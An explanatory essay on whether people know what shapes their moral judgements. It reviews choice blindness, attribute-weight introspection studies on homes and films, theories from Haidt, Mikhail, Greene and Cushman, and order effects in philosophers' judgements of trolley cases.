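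The two sets of ratings correlated at .66. About half of the ratings (49%) changed, by an average of nearly two points, and 14% crossed the midpoint. More than half of the participants crossed it on at least one dilemma.

Most of these changes don't seem to have come from further thought. A considered change of mind should last, but when 241 of the participants rated the dilemmas a third time, ratings that had changed before were more likely to change again. People who said they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that some of the instability may be measurement error.

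The share that crossed the midpoint is close to what Strandberg and colleagues found for political answers they had not altered. Those answers were nearly as likely to cross the midpoint within minutes as within a week, so much of the change may come from people marking the same opinion differently on different occasions.

Ordinary drift in people's ratings is much too small to explain why they accept half of all reversals. In Hall and colleagues' survey, an accepted reversal moved the rating by an average of 4.4 points on a 9-point scale. But drift matters for the effects of contact and intention that Cushman and colleagues asked people to explain, because those effects averaged only about half a point. Some participants were probably trying to explain a difference that would not have appeared in their ratings a week later.

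### Reasons for an answer nobody gave

Lena's argument for permitting surveillance cannot be what led her to oppose it. Choice blindness experiments therefore give researchers explanations that cannot be true of the original answers, which are rarely available. The raters found that these explanations fitted the reversed answers well, so a fluent, fitting argument is poor evidence that the speaker reached her judgement that way. This holds even if some participants noticed the reversal and played along, because a listener could not have told that from their arguments.

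Strandberg and colleagues raise the possibility that all introspective reports are confabulation. They point out that explanations of swapped and unswapped answers show no differences in meaning or emotion. But similar explanations can have different origins, just as two students can give the same exam answer when one remembered it and the other guessed. Most adults have heard arguments on both sides of the surveillance debate, so Lena could argue for either side whether or not she remembers her original reasons.

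The method also doesn't identify the factors behind Lena's first answer. The researchers change the statement only after she has rated it, so they don't learn whether she was moved by privacy, distrust of the government or the scale of the monitoring. Her reaction to the reversal shows only whether she has kept track of her verdict. She may have lost track of it despite knowing at the time why she gave it, or she may remember it and still be wrong about what produced it. To find out what influenced her, researchers would have to vary features of the monitoring before she answers.

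## How accurately can people say how much each factor counted?

To measure how much each factor counted for a particular person, researchers need her to make many choices between options that differ in several features at once. Morris and colleagues collected such choices about homes and films. These aren't moral choices, but the study is some of the most careful work on whether people know how much each factor counts for them.

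### Working backwards from choices

Ines is choosing between two homes to rent. They differ in size, kitchen quality and quietness, and each feature has a score from 0 (the worst available) to 1 (the best). The standard model assumes that she multiplies each score by the weight she gives that feature and adds up the results:

value = (size weight × size) + (kitchen weight × kitchen) + (quiet weight × quiet)

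Suppose her weights are 0.8 for size, 0.4 for the kitchen and 0.1 for quiet. Home A is large with a poor kitchen and scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, so its value is 0.72 + 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.85. Home B is smaller with an excellent kitchen and scores 0.4, 1.0 and 0.5, so its value is 0.77.

People don't always pick the option they value more, especially when it's close. The model therefore predicts only a probability, which rises with the lead that A has over B:

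chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × lead))

Here e is about 2.718, and k measures how consistently Ines follows her own values. If k is 0, she picks at random. If k is 5, she has a 60% chance of picking A with its lead of 0.08, and would have a 92% chance if the lead were 0.5.

The researchers estimate her weights from her choices. A computer searches for the weights that would make those choices most probable. If she keeps taking large homes with bad kitchens, a high weight on size will fit her choices better than a low one. Morris and colleagues tested their version of this procedure on simulated choosers whose weights they had set, and it recovered those weights almost perfectly.

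The researchers now ask Ines how much each feature counted, and her answers amount to weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. These correlate with her fitted weights at about 0.93, and the average error is 0.13 (the mean of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1). Despite this apparently close match, Ines thinks that size counted only slightly more than the kitchen, when it counted twice as much. Her reported weights would give A a value of 0.74 and B a value of 0.84, so they wrongly predict that she will prefer B.

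A correlation can be perfect when the magnitudes are wrong. If Ines had reported 0.7, 0.5 and 0.35, the correlation would be exactly 1, but she would be saying that size counted twice as much as quiet when it actually counted eight times as much. In moral judgments, such ratios determine how many lives it would take to change someone's mind about Frank.

The average error has a different weakness. Doubling all the weights and halving k would leave every prediction the same. Researchers can therefore infer from people's choices how the weights compare with each other, but the overall size of the weights depends partly on assumptions they build into the model.

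### A hundred choices between homes or films

In each study by Morris and colleagues, participants made 100 choices between two options, with a table listing nine attributes of each. The options were imaginary homes in two studies and real films in the third, where participants had to watch the trailer of one of the films they had chosen. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it later. Afterwards, participants rated each attribute on a scale from "Didn't care about it at all" to "It completely determined my choices".

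Some people don't weigh things up as Ines does. They look at a single attribute, count every attribute they care about equally, or note only which option is better on each attribute and ignore by how much. Morris and colleagues combined these three shortcuts into six possible methods of choosing, including one with no shortcuts, and estimated which method each person had used. Only 40% of participants seemed to use the method with no shortcuts.

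| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, for each person's three most heavily weighted attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Average error in a weight | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
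| Reported the right method of choosing (17% by guessing) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The second row of correlations matters because about half the people choosing homes used only one attribute and could get a perfect score by naming it. The third row matters because people may know which attributes they ignored without knowing how they ranked the rest. The correlations for homes stay high in both rows. For films, the correlation in the third row is modest, but a correlation across three numbers is bound to be noisy.

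Morris and colleagues describe the errors as between a twentieth and a tenth of the range, because weights could run from −1 to 1. This slightly understates the errors, because the realistic range for many attributes is 0 to 1. Hardly anyone wants a worse kitchen, for example. On that narrower range, the errors are between an eighth and a fifth.

People were less accurate about their method. They did much better than guessing, but more than half of them got at least one of the three shortcuts wrong. Ines might know that she cared most about size without knowing whether she had compared the homes' square footage or only noted which was larger.

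Accuracy also varied widely among participants, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Participants took many other tests, including a questionnaire about how much insight they thought they had into themselves, but none reliably predicted who would be accurate. So people's confidence in their self-knowledge is a poor guide to whether they have it.

Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their average prediction, 0.44, was too low. The highest prediction was 0.80, which three of them made, and senior faculty were furthest off, with an average of 0.32. But the experts also predicted, on average, that 36% of people would report the right method, and this was almost exactly correct.

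### What an observer could work out

Ines might have reached her answers by noticing that she kept picking large homes. To test this, Morris and colleagues recruited another 421 people as observers and paired each with someone from the first homes study or the film study. The observer saw all 100 of that person's choices, clicked on the same options, and then answered the same questions about how the person had chosen. Unlike the original participants, observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

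The people who had made the choices still did better than observers. For homes, their reported weights correlated with the fitted weights at an average of 0.80, compared with about 0.63 for observers. For films, the figures were 0.57 and about 0.32. The choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely than observers to name the right method.

This meets Nisbett and Wilson's standard for evidence of introspection. But 0.63 is a high score for a stranger, so a stranger can work out much of what people know about their choices of homes.

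The advantage might also come from private knowledge that isn't introspection. Ines may have known for years that she hates small rooms, and an observer wouldn't know that. Morris and colleagues argue against this explanation because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the person they were watching in age, race and similar characteristics. The researchers accept that neither point is decisive. Ines could know that she hates small rooms after renting only one home, and another woman of her age would have no reason to know it.

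Over 100 similar choices, many people probably settle on a policy, such as "take the bigger one unless the kitchen is awful", and then know their weights because they decided on them. This is first-person knowledge, but Nisbett and Wilson never denied that people know their own plans. People who recoil from Frank's push on first reading haven't adopted a policy about footbridges, so they can't know their weights in this way.

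Morris and colleagues suggest testing whether people can report how small visual cues have changed the way they choose between options. Such cues can change choices in ways that would be hard to guess, so if people could report the changes accurately, neither a plan nor a theory about themselves would easily explain their accuracy.

### Why older studies found less

Psychologists were comparing reported weights with fitted ones by the early 1970s, and most of them found less self-knowledge than Morris and colleagues did. One reason may be that the older studies assumed everyone used the full weighing method. Suppose Ines gives each home one point for every feature on which it beats the other. If researchers fit a model in which the size of each difference matters, they may estimate weights she never used, and her correct report will look wrong.

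Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, point to a similar problem with the simple regressions in those studies, which assume that more of an attribute is always better or always worse. This assumption fails for someone who wants a house that is neither too small nor too large. A straight line fitted to her choices would be almost flat, as if she didn't care about size, so her report that size mattered a lot would count as a mistake.

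Many of the older studies also tested small groups of students, whose choices had no consequences for them. Some compared group averages, as Nisbett and Bellows did with the job applicant who spilled coffee. An average reveals little about any individual, and it can make a group seem more accurate than its members because, as Cash and Oppenheimer note, individual errors tend to cancel out.

### Fourteen choices instead of a hundred

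Cash and Oppenheimer also worry that making 100 choices tires people and leads them to look at only one attribute, as may have happened to half of those choosing homes. Their own method, Knowledge of Weights, needs only 14 choices, each between three options with six attributes. With so few choices per person, the statistical model also uses the pattern in the whole sample to estimate each person's weights.

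An attribute's weight is the difference in value between the level of it that a person likes best and the level she likes least, divided by the sum of these differences for all six attributes. If the difference is 3 for commuting time and the six differences add up to 12, commuting time has a weight of 25%. Participants report their weights in the same form, by dividing 100% among the attributes according to how much each counted in their choices.

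Cash and Oppenheimer studied 825 people who chose between homes, jobs, colleges or romantic partners. The average correlation between the weights people reported and the weights fitted to their choices was between 0.48 and 0.51 for all four kinds of choice. In another study, with 220 people choosing songs, it was 0.39.

These figures measure something different from the much higher 0.80. Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person across the nine attributes, so someone could score fairly well just by knowing what most renters care about. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated a correlation for each attribute across people. This correlation is high only if, for example, the people who say they gave commuting time an unusually large weight really did.

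Someone with perfect self-knowledge would also be expected to score well below 1, because 14 choices give only a rough estimate of a person's weights. When Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose exactly as their reported weights implied, the correlations were only 0.59 to 0.65. The gap between real and perfect self-knowledge is clearer on another measure. The reported and fitted weights predicted different choices in 14% to 17% of cases for real people, compared with 6% or 7% for the simulated people.

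Perhaps the best evidence for self-knowledge comes from 239 people who did the homes task twice, one or two days apart. The weights fitted to their first set of choices predicted 84% of the second set. The weights they reported the first time predicted 82%, compared with 33% for guessing. So people's reports of what had mattered to them predicted their later choices almost as well as an analysis of their behaviour did. Some of this success may come from easy choices that any sensible weights would predict, and Cash and Oppenheimer had no observers for comparison.

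The same people's reported weights were more stable (an average correlation of 0.76 between the two occasions) than their fitted weights (0.47). Cash and Oppenheimer calculate that the correlation for fitted weights would have been about 0.75 if people had applied their first-day preferences consistently. So when a report and a set of choices disagree, the error isn't always in the report. Ines may have a settled view of what she wants in a home but apply it carelessly.

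### Biases and selfish motives

People are happy to admit that they care about size and kitchens. Influences they would rather not have should be harder to report. In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) gave 727 people tasks designed to produce 11 well-known biases. One was the anchoring effect, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. Participants then said whether and how each bias had affected them.

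Participants' reports of influence correlated with the actual influence at between 0.3 and 0.45. This is well above zero, so people have some idea when a bias is affecting them, contrary to what researchers studying disgust and self-interest often assumed. But correlations of that size mean that the reports account for only about 9% to 20% of the differences in influence. The reports also need not come from introspection. Someone shown an arbitrary number before making an estimate may well suspect that it is meant to sway them.

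*Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* (Carlson and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to ethics because some of the motives it covers were prosocial, meaning that they concerned benefits to others. Five experiments with 2,191 people compared how much people said they wanted various outcomes with the preferences their choices revealed. A poster on the same question, *Bridging self-report and choice modelling to investigate the accuracy of self-inferred preferences*, describes a similar task in which participants made 52 choices that could earn money for themselves or for a charity.

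People's reports correlated strongly with their choices and were more accurate than observers' guesses. When the researchers changed people's social preferences experimentally, the reports changed to match. Yu and colleagues found that people who had watched a selfish peer could not reliably say how much they had changed. The two findings seem to conflict, but Yu's participants had to compare their present choices with earlier ones. A person may know how much she cares about a stranger's pain now without remembering how much she cared an hour ago.

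Carlson and colleagues also found that people whose motives conflicted with their own standards tended to give a distorted account of how prosocial they were. Morris and colleagues expect similar trouble with social choices in general, since people may not want to know about their prejudices or may not want to disclose them. The distorted reports still had some value, but distortion is most likely on the questions where moral psychologists most need accurate answers.

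### Has anyone done this with moral judgements?

No published study seems to have used individual people's verdicts on moral cases to estimate how much weight each person gave each factor, and then compared those estimates with the weights they reported, although several studies come close.

In *On Justifying Punishment*, the study closest to this question, Carlsmith (2008) asked 133 people to assign punishments to criminals and explain what justified them. The punishments depended on what the offender deserved (retribution), not on what would prevent future crimes (deterrence). But people's justifications did not correlate with how retributively they had punished. Carlsmith concludes that people are unable to know their own motivations.

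This result is much worse than any of those for homes and films, but the conclusion is too strong. With 133 people, a correlation of zero has a margin of error of about 0.17 either way, so the study could easily have missed a weak link. People may also have taken the question to be about why society should punish at all, rather than what influenced the sentences they chose. And someone who believes in deterrence might give longer sentences for serious crimes because she thinks they most need deterring. Carlsmith replies that if deterrence works, the threat alone prevents the crime, so a believer in it needn't worry about punishing minor crimes too harshly. The theory may imply this, but an ordinary person who says "deterrence" may not have reasoned that far.

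Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a donated kidney. Participants compared pairs of patients on features such as years of life gained, dependents and time on the waiting list. Many said that assigning weights to features best described what they were doing. When the interviewers asked for those weights, people could say only which features counted more than others. One spoke of "weighing the chance of success of the transplant more heavily than other factors". Participants also tended to confuse how they had decided with the policy they would recommend.

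Each person made only three comparisons, so the interviews could not test whether these accounts were right. They suggest that fitting weights would be harder for choices about kidneys than for choices about homes. One participant thought it mattered whether a patient had dependents, but not whether there were one or two. Others counted only young dependents. The model that Morris and colleagues used does not let one factor's weight depend on another factor, so it might make these people's accounts look inaccurate even if they were perfectly accurate.

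Another participant said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, but then noticed being drawn to them, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". The participant noticed this unwanted influence while thinking aloud, which is when Ericsson and Simon would expect reports to be most reliable.

Moral weights may also be less stable than the method requires. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), researchers fitted models to the same people's kidney decisions in different sessions and found that the models' predictions differed significantly. If a person's weights change between sessions, an accurate report of their weights on Monday will look wrong when researchers compare it with their choices on Thursday.

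Other studies have collected both choices and statements about what matters, but for different purposes. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) asked people which attributes of patients morally ought to count, and used the answers to choose which attributes to calculate weights for. The Moral Machine, a website about whom a self-driving car should spare, let visitors set sliders for nine factors, including age and the number of lives saved. But according to Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?*, each slider started where the visitor's earlier choices had put it. Anyone who left it there may have been agreeing with the website, much as people in choice blindness experiments agree with the paper in front of them.

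Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2026), in *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)*, asked people how they had made a particular moral decision. In one of their dilemmas, a surgeon with one donor heart can follow the waiting list or give the heart to a younger patient with a better chance of survival. After deciding, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they had relied on rules, consequences, intuition and deliberation. Those who reported relying on rules were much more likely to have chosen the option that followed the rule, and those who reported relying on consequences were more likely to have chosen the other option.

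The reports fit the decisions, but participants gave them afterwards, and anyone who knew that a participant had followed the waiting list could have guessed that she would say she relied on rules. A stronger test would check whether her report predicts how she responds when the younger patient's advantage grows from 5 years of life to 40.

### A feature without a label

The results for homes and films are most likely to carry over to moral decisions that resemble them, such as comparing patients on a list of medical facts. Someone who decides many such cases can see what the factors are, settle on priorities and remember them. (Language models have also had to report their weights after choices of this kind.)

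These results are less likely to carry over to Evan and Dennis. Morris and colleagues suspect that people know less about an attribute's influence when nobody presents it explicitly, and the intention principle depends on whether the death is necessary to the plan, which the stories never state. If researchers listed that attribute in a table and varied it over 100 cases, participants could probably report its weight quite well, but only because the researchers had pointed it out to them.

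Researchers could instead leave the feature unlabelled in the stories and name it only at the end, when they ask how much it counted. Some participants would then give it a high weight because it sounds like a good reason, but observers who had read the same stories and seen the same verdicts would be just as likely to do so. If the participants still reported the weight more accurately than the observers did, that would be evidence that they knew something about their response to the feature, even if they could not have named it themselves.

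## Why would the sources of a judgement be hidden, and where do stated reasons come from?

Most people struggle to explain why they judge Evan more harshly than Dennis, and psychologists have several theories about this difficulty. According to some, people could never discover by introspection what led to their judgement, either because they have no access to the process or because they never stored a reason. According to another, they could discover it if they learned where to look.

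### The lawyer and the judge

Haidt (2001) set out the social intuitionist model in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*. In this model, someone who hears about Julie and Mark has an intuition, such as a flash of revulsion, and the judgement follows at once. Reasoning, by which Haidt means thinking in steps that are at least partly conscious, usually starts only when another person wants a justification. The person who made the judgement then builds a case for it as a lawyer would, although she may feel that she is looking for the truth.

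In Haidt's account, people argue for their moral judgements mainly to persuade others. When an argument works, it gives listeners a new intuition, and sometimes hearing the verdict alone is enough to sway them. Haidt allows that people can also reason their way to a verdict, or change their own intuitions by reflecting in private, but he expects both to be less common.

Haidt uses the model to reinterpret older findings. In 1991 Elliot Turiel and colleagues found that people who condemned abortion generally believed life begins at conception, while those who accepted it generally thought life begins later. They took the belief to explain the judgement. Haidt points out that the correlation would look the same if a gut feeling against abortion came first and produced the belief. He also cites a 1993 study in Brazil and the United States about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a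 toilet with the national flag. Most participants said nobody was hurt, yet they usually condemned the acts. Their answers about whether watching an act would bother them predicted their judgements better than their claims about harm did. This fits the model, but people may also be bothered by watching an act because they already think it is wrong.

If people come up with reasons after reaching a verdict, they should also be able to give good reasons for verdicts they never reached, and in choice blindness experiments they do. But the model doesn't explain why people can name physical contact more easily than intention as a factor in their judgements.

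Conscious reasoning probably also does more than Haidt's model suggests. David Pizarro and Paul Bloom raised this objection in 2003, and Hauser, Young and Cushman accept it in *Reviving Rawls’s Linguistic Analogy*. Most people have no ready intuition about a new fertility treatment, so they want to know what it involves and whom it affects before they work out a verdict. Afterwards they can judge similar cases without thinking. An instant judgement may therefore come from reasoning the person did years ago and might still remember. In *Our multi-system moral psychology*, Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) likewise describe deliberation about right and wrong as a fairly common experience, and cite brain imaging and reaction times in support.

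### A grammar of action

Hauser and colleagues also see a gap in Haidt's account. Most of us condemn a mother who hits her three-year-old for no reason, but we judge a three-year-old who hits his mother quite differently, even though the people and the movement are the same. So before we can feel anything about an act, our minds have to work out who did what to whom, and with what intention.

Some researchers think moral judgement follows rules that people use without being able to state them, like the rules of grammar. The legal scholar John Mikhail (2017) describes moral judgement as innate, unconscious and inaccessible to introspection. In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), he proposes that people solve trolley cases with tacit knowledge of two rules. One prohibits intentional battery, which is harmful contact the victim has not agreed to. The other, double effect, permits an otherwise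 forbidden act if the harm is only a side effect, the good outweighs it and there is no better option.

To apply these rules to Evan, a reader has to build a structure that the text doesn't supply. She works out what pulling the lever causes, picks out the survival of the five as the good effect, and assumes it is Evan's goal. Then she traces the causal steps from the lever to that goal. Those steps are part of his plan, and any other effect he foresees is a side effect.

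| | Evan | Dennis |
|---|---|---|
| What pulling the lever causes | A man falls in front of the boxcar | The boxcar turns onto a side track, and a man falls onto that track |
| Path from the lever to the goal | Lever, fall, collision, slower boxcar, five survive | Lever, turn, five survive |
| Is the collision on the path? | Yes, so it is a means | No, so it is a side effect |
| Result | Intentional battery, so forbidden | Double effect applies, so permissible |

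If readers analyse a story unconsciously, they are aware only of the story and their verdict. This would explain why they can more easily cite a push, which the story describes, than the use of harm as a means to an end, which they infer unconsciously.

The size of the effects is harder to explain. The two rules forbid Evan's act and permit Dennis's, but participants rated the acts only half a point apart, and most people accepted Ned's similar use of a man's body. So the rules can be at most one of several influences on these judgements.

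The strong version of the theory also has a problem. It holds that the analysis alone produces the verdict and emotion only follows, so, as Hauser and colleagues note, people with damaged emotional responses should still judge normally. But people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region that helps bring feelings into decisions, are more willing than others to accept acts like Frank's. Hardly anyone would dispute the weak version, on which the analysis comes first but emotion or reasoning may still decide the verdict.

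Hauser and colleagues also mention that knowing the rules of grammar doesn't change how linguists talk, but someone who learns which principles shape her moral judgements may start to apply them deliberately, or may reject them. Some participants rejected the principle that causing harm through physical contact is worse than causing the same harm without it.

### Two processes in conflict

Joshua Greene explains the trolley verdicts as a conflict between two processes. An automatic emotional response opposes harming someone up close, while controlled reasoning favours saving more people. Denise turning the train triggers little of the emotional response, so most people accept it. Frank's push triggers both processes. In a 2008 experiment, Greene and colleagues found that giving people extra mental work while they judged such cases slowed judgements in favour of saving more lives, which suggests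 these judgements take deliberate effort.

On this account, people should find it easy to explain the verdicts they reach by controlled reasoning. Someone who accepts Frank's act can cite the five lives it saves, but a person who condemns it may have only a feeling to report.

Even when people can easily state a principle that fits their judgements, such as the action principle, they may not have used it when they judged. *The Philosopher in the Theater*, by Cushman and Greene, describes a brain-imaging study that tested whether people consciously use the action principle. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region associated with deliberately applying abstract rules, was more active when participants judged harmful omissions than when they judged harmful actions. The activity was greatest in those who condemned omissions most. If participants had been applying a rule that excuses omissions,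 it should have been greatest in those who excused them most. Condemning an omission therefore seems to take effort that condemning an action does not. This evidence is indirect, since activity in one region can mean several things.

However, the contrast between emotion and reasoning is too crude to explain everything. The controlled process needs feeling too, because knowing that five is more than one won't motivate anyone who doesn't care about the five. And the automatic response must involve a good deal of analysis if it depends on whether a death is a means to an end. In 2013 Cushman therefore proposed a different division, taken from research on how animals and machines learn from reward.

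### A feeling without a record

In Cushman's proposal, one process works out what an act will lead to and values the act by its outcomes. The other learns a value for the act itself. Each time someone performs the act in a certain kind of situation, the stored value moves part of the way towards the result:

new value = old value + learning rate × (result − old value)

For example, a child's value for shoving people starts at 0, every shove ends in tears and a scolding worth −10, and the learning rate is 0.3. The value is −3 after one shove, −5.1 after two and about −6.6 after three. Shoving now feels bad, but this process has stored only the number, and nobody could work out from −6.6 what was wrong with shoving.

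Rats sometimes behave as if they had learned this way. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may keep pressing when it is full, because pressing has acquired a value of its own. In a 2012 study by Cushman and others, people performed pretend violence, such as using a hammer to hit a pipe that stood in for someone's leg. This narrowed their blood vessels, a sign of aversion, more than watching someone else do it or making similar nonviolent movements. They knew that nobody would get hurt, so the expected outcome can't explain the reaction.

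By the time an adult reads about Frank, she has learned to give pushing people a strongly negative value, partly from experience and partly from what she has seen and heard. She can see that the push saves four lives on balance, but it still feels wrong. She never stored a reason with the aversion, so if someone presses her for one, she can only search the outcomes for something bad. This may be why people who condemn Julie and Mark bring up birth defects, even though the two used contraception.

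All three principles from 2006 fit the proposal. An omission involves no act that could trigger the aversion, and physical contact is typical of the violence people learn to avoid. To explain the intention principle, Cushman suggests that people also learn values for the steps in a plan. Adopting the aim "harm a person" has usually ended badly, unlike adopting "divert a train", and only Evan's plan includes the aim of harming a person. If so, people should find it easier to name an act they recoil from than a step in someone's plan, but they couldn't say why either one matters.

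Cushman accepts that learning cannot fully explain moral intuitions. The aversion to incest, for instance, seems to depend partly on an evolved way of recognising kin. People can also state many rules about types of action, such as a ban on eating pork, so valuing an act in itself doesn't always leave them unable to explain their judgement. The learning account implies that shoving someone with your hands should seem worse than shoving him just as hard with your buttocks, because only the first is a typical way of hurting people. This would make a good test, which Cushman left for future research.

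### Looking elsewhere

Adam Morris, who led the studies of homes and films, offers a more hopeful explanation in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*. The title refers to an experiment in which people busy with a task fail to see a gorilla walk through the scene in front of them, though they see it easily once they attend to it. Morris suggests that people miss many of their own mental steps in the same way, because their attention is elsewhere. Someone reading about Frank is thinking about the man on the bridge, not about how she is reaching her verdict.

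Morris doesn't expect attention to reveal everything. People often estimate how common murder is by how easily examples come to mind. They might learn to notice that they are calling up examples, but not how their memory retrieves them. Similarly, a reader might notice that her unease began at the push, or that she pictured the man's body stopping the train, without observing how this led to her judgement.

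If Morris is right, training should make people's reports more accurate, and a few results point that way. People could accurately report their implicit attitudes (their quick positive or negative reactions to social groups) when researchers directed their attention to them. People were also less prone to choice blindness after an interviewer guided them through describing their experience. Morris calls such evidence suggestive at best, partly because the training may only have made people better at self-inference.

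He proposes using training that reveals nothing about the process under study, such as a meditation course, and also giving it to observers. Participants should also have to report something hard to guess. For example, people tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, but not if the showings all come one right after another. If trained participants could tell that familiarity had influenced them in the first case but not the second, they would probably be noticing the influence rather than theorising about it.

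Training people in introspection could also help decide between the explanations. If Mikhail is right, it shouldn't improve their reports at all. If Cushman is right, attention might reveal the aversion and what set it off, but there would be no reason behind the aversion. A large improvement in people's reports of the intention principle would therefore favour Morris. A lack of improvement would be weaker evidence against him, since he thinks introspection takes long practice.

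### Answering anyway

People who don't know what moved them usually still give an answer. Nisbett and Wilson thought these answers come from shared theories about what causes what. Ten years earlier, Daryl Bem had argued that people learn about themselves largely by watching their own behaviour, and that others reward them for explaining it in terms of beliefs and desires. Bortolotti adds that a plausible explanation is more attractive than "I don't know" because it lets people keep seeing themselves as competent agents who do things for good reasons.

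Reasons also help people to win others over and escape blame. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in 2011 that this is the main purpose of reasoning. People may even be more persuasive if they believe their own arguments, since they will sound sincere.

Someone trying to infer her own motives should give much the same account to everyone, whereas someone trying to persuade should choose reasons that suit her listener. Most experiments on moral justification cannot show which of the two participants were doing, because they explained themselves only to a researcher or a website.

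### A useful fiction

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, asks why people come to believe the reasons they invent. After people choose between a toaster and a radio they value about equally, they value the chosen one more and are more likely to choose it again. This happens even when an experimenter falsely convinces them that they made a choice.

Cushman argues that instincts, habits and social norms contain useful information, but people can't reason with it until they have turned it into beliefs and desires. In Fiji, custom forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood, most of it toxic. A woman might avoid shellfish only because everyone else does. If she explains her behaviour by supposing that shellfish is dangerous, she is wrong about why she avoided it, but she has formed a true belief about shellfish. She can then use that belief to work out that she shouldn't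 feed shellfish to her baby either.

Cushman compares this to working backwards from an action with Bayes' rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(beliefs and desires | action) ∝ P(action | beliefs and desires) × P(beliefs and desires)

Suppose the woman initially thinks there is a 30% chance that she believes shellfish is dangerous. She would avoid it 90% of the time if she believed this and 10% of the time if she did not. After seeing herself avoid it, she should raise the 30% to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. If she then adopts the belief, she will be right because the custom was a good one, even though the calculation wrongly treats her behaviour as the result of reasoning.

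Something similar could happen with a moral intuition. A person who recoils from Frank's push may explain her reaction by saying that nobody should be used as a tool. If she then applies that principle to later cases, it will produce those judgements even though it did not produce her first one. A researcher who met her only then might correctly conclude that she knows why she makes them.

Whether rationalisation helps depends largely on the original response. Someone who rationalises a prejudice picked up from her neighbours will acquire false beliefs to go with it. Cushman accepts that rationalisation sometimes misleads people but thinks it is beneficial on average. Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020), in *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, challenge the claim that it gives people more accurate beliefs and suggest that the benefit may be predictability instead.

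### Do people believe their own explanations?

It is also unclear whether people think the reasons they give caused their judgements. According to *Awareness of Unawareness* (2019), people explain their moral judgements by justifying them, more or less independently of what caused them, and probably think about them the same way in private. Some are well aware that they can't identify the cause by introspection. Those who aren't aware of this don't necessarily believe that their explanation came from introspection.

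The 2006 experiment cannot settle this, because Cushman and colleagues asked participants only to justify their ratings. Researchers could ask a participant separately what led her to the verdict and what makes it right. If she answered "I don't know" to the first question and gave a principle for the second, it would be wrong to call that confabulation.

But people are sometimes wrong about causes. Almost all the shoppers in the stocking study denied that position had influenced them, and they can't have meant that denial as a justification. So the article's argument is a good reason to reinterpret many moral explanations, but not to conclude that people rarely misjudge what influenced them.

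### From verdicts to principles

Philosophers and judges also look for reasons that fit their intuitions, though usually with more care. Cushman and Greene argue that general moral principles come from judgements about particular cases, and that these judgements depend on ways of thinking that aren't specific to morality.

Cushman and Greene's main example is the action principle, which holds that causing harm is worse than allowing it. Suppose John rolls a ball at some pins, and Jane merely lets a ball roll into them. People are more inclined to say that John caused the pins to fall and that he meant them to. Even infants of six or seven months expect a hand that always reaches for a ball to do so again, but they form no expectation about a hand that always avoids it. If a child stood in place of the pins, John would seem to have done something worse than Jane. People who reach enough verdicts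 like this can notice the pattern and state it as a principle. In 1997 the US Supreme Court relied on the distinction between killing and letting die when it upheld New York's ban on physician-assisted suicide. If Cushman and Greene are right, that distinction owes more to how people ordinarily think about causes and intentions than to a special moral grammar.

People don't adopt every principle that would fit their intuitions, as the participants who disowned contact show. They adjust principles and intuitions to each other until the two agree, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. But the order in which they consider cases can affect the result. Cushman and Greene report that philosophers were more likely to endorse double effect if they had judged a case like Denise's before a case like Frank's than if they had judged them in the reverse order. These philosophers could state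 the principle and presumably argue for it, but few would have listed the order of the cases among their reasons.

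## Do expertise and reflection reveal or correct the sources?

The finding that philosophers were more likely to endorse double effect if they first judged a case like Denise's comes from a study of moral expertise. Training and careful thought could show a person what produced her judgement, or improve the judgement even if she never finds out. Similarly, drivers who know that a wing mirror makes cars look further away can leave extra room without ever noticing the distortion. Researchers have mostly tested whether verdicts change, which is easier to measure than self-knowledge.

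### Philosophers and the order of cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of moral cases to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics, and varied which case came first. One pair was a case like Denise's (Switch) and one like Frank's (Push). Other pairs compared a drunk driver who hits a tree with one who hits a girl, and snatching a drowning person's life vest with failing to offer him one.

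The table shows how many people gave Switch and Push the same rating on a 7-point scale.

| | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| People outside universities | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD who specialised or were competent in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People who have just condemned the push tend to judge Switch more harshly to match, but accepting Switch first mostly doesn't make people more accepting of the push. Philosophers showed this pattern about as often as everyone else.

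The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers endorsed. At the end of the study, 62% of those who had seen Switch first endorsed double effect, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. When the order of the drunk-driving cases also encouraged the same pattern, the figures were 70% and 28%.

For someone who has never seen a trolley case, rating Switch differently after judging Push may be a sensible response to new information, because Push gives her a useful comparison. This is a weaker defense of the philosophers' results, because most philosophers have already seen both cases.

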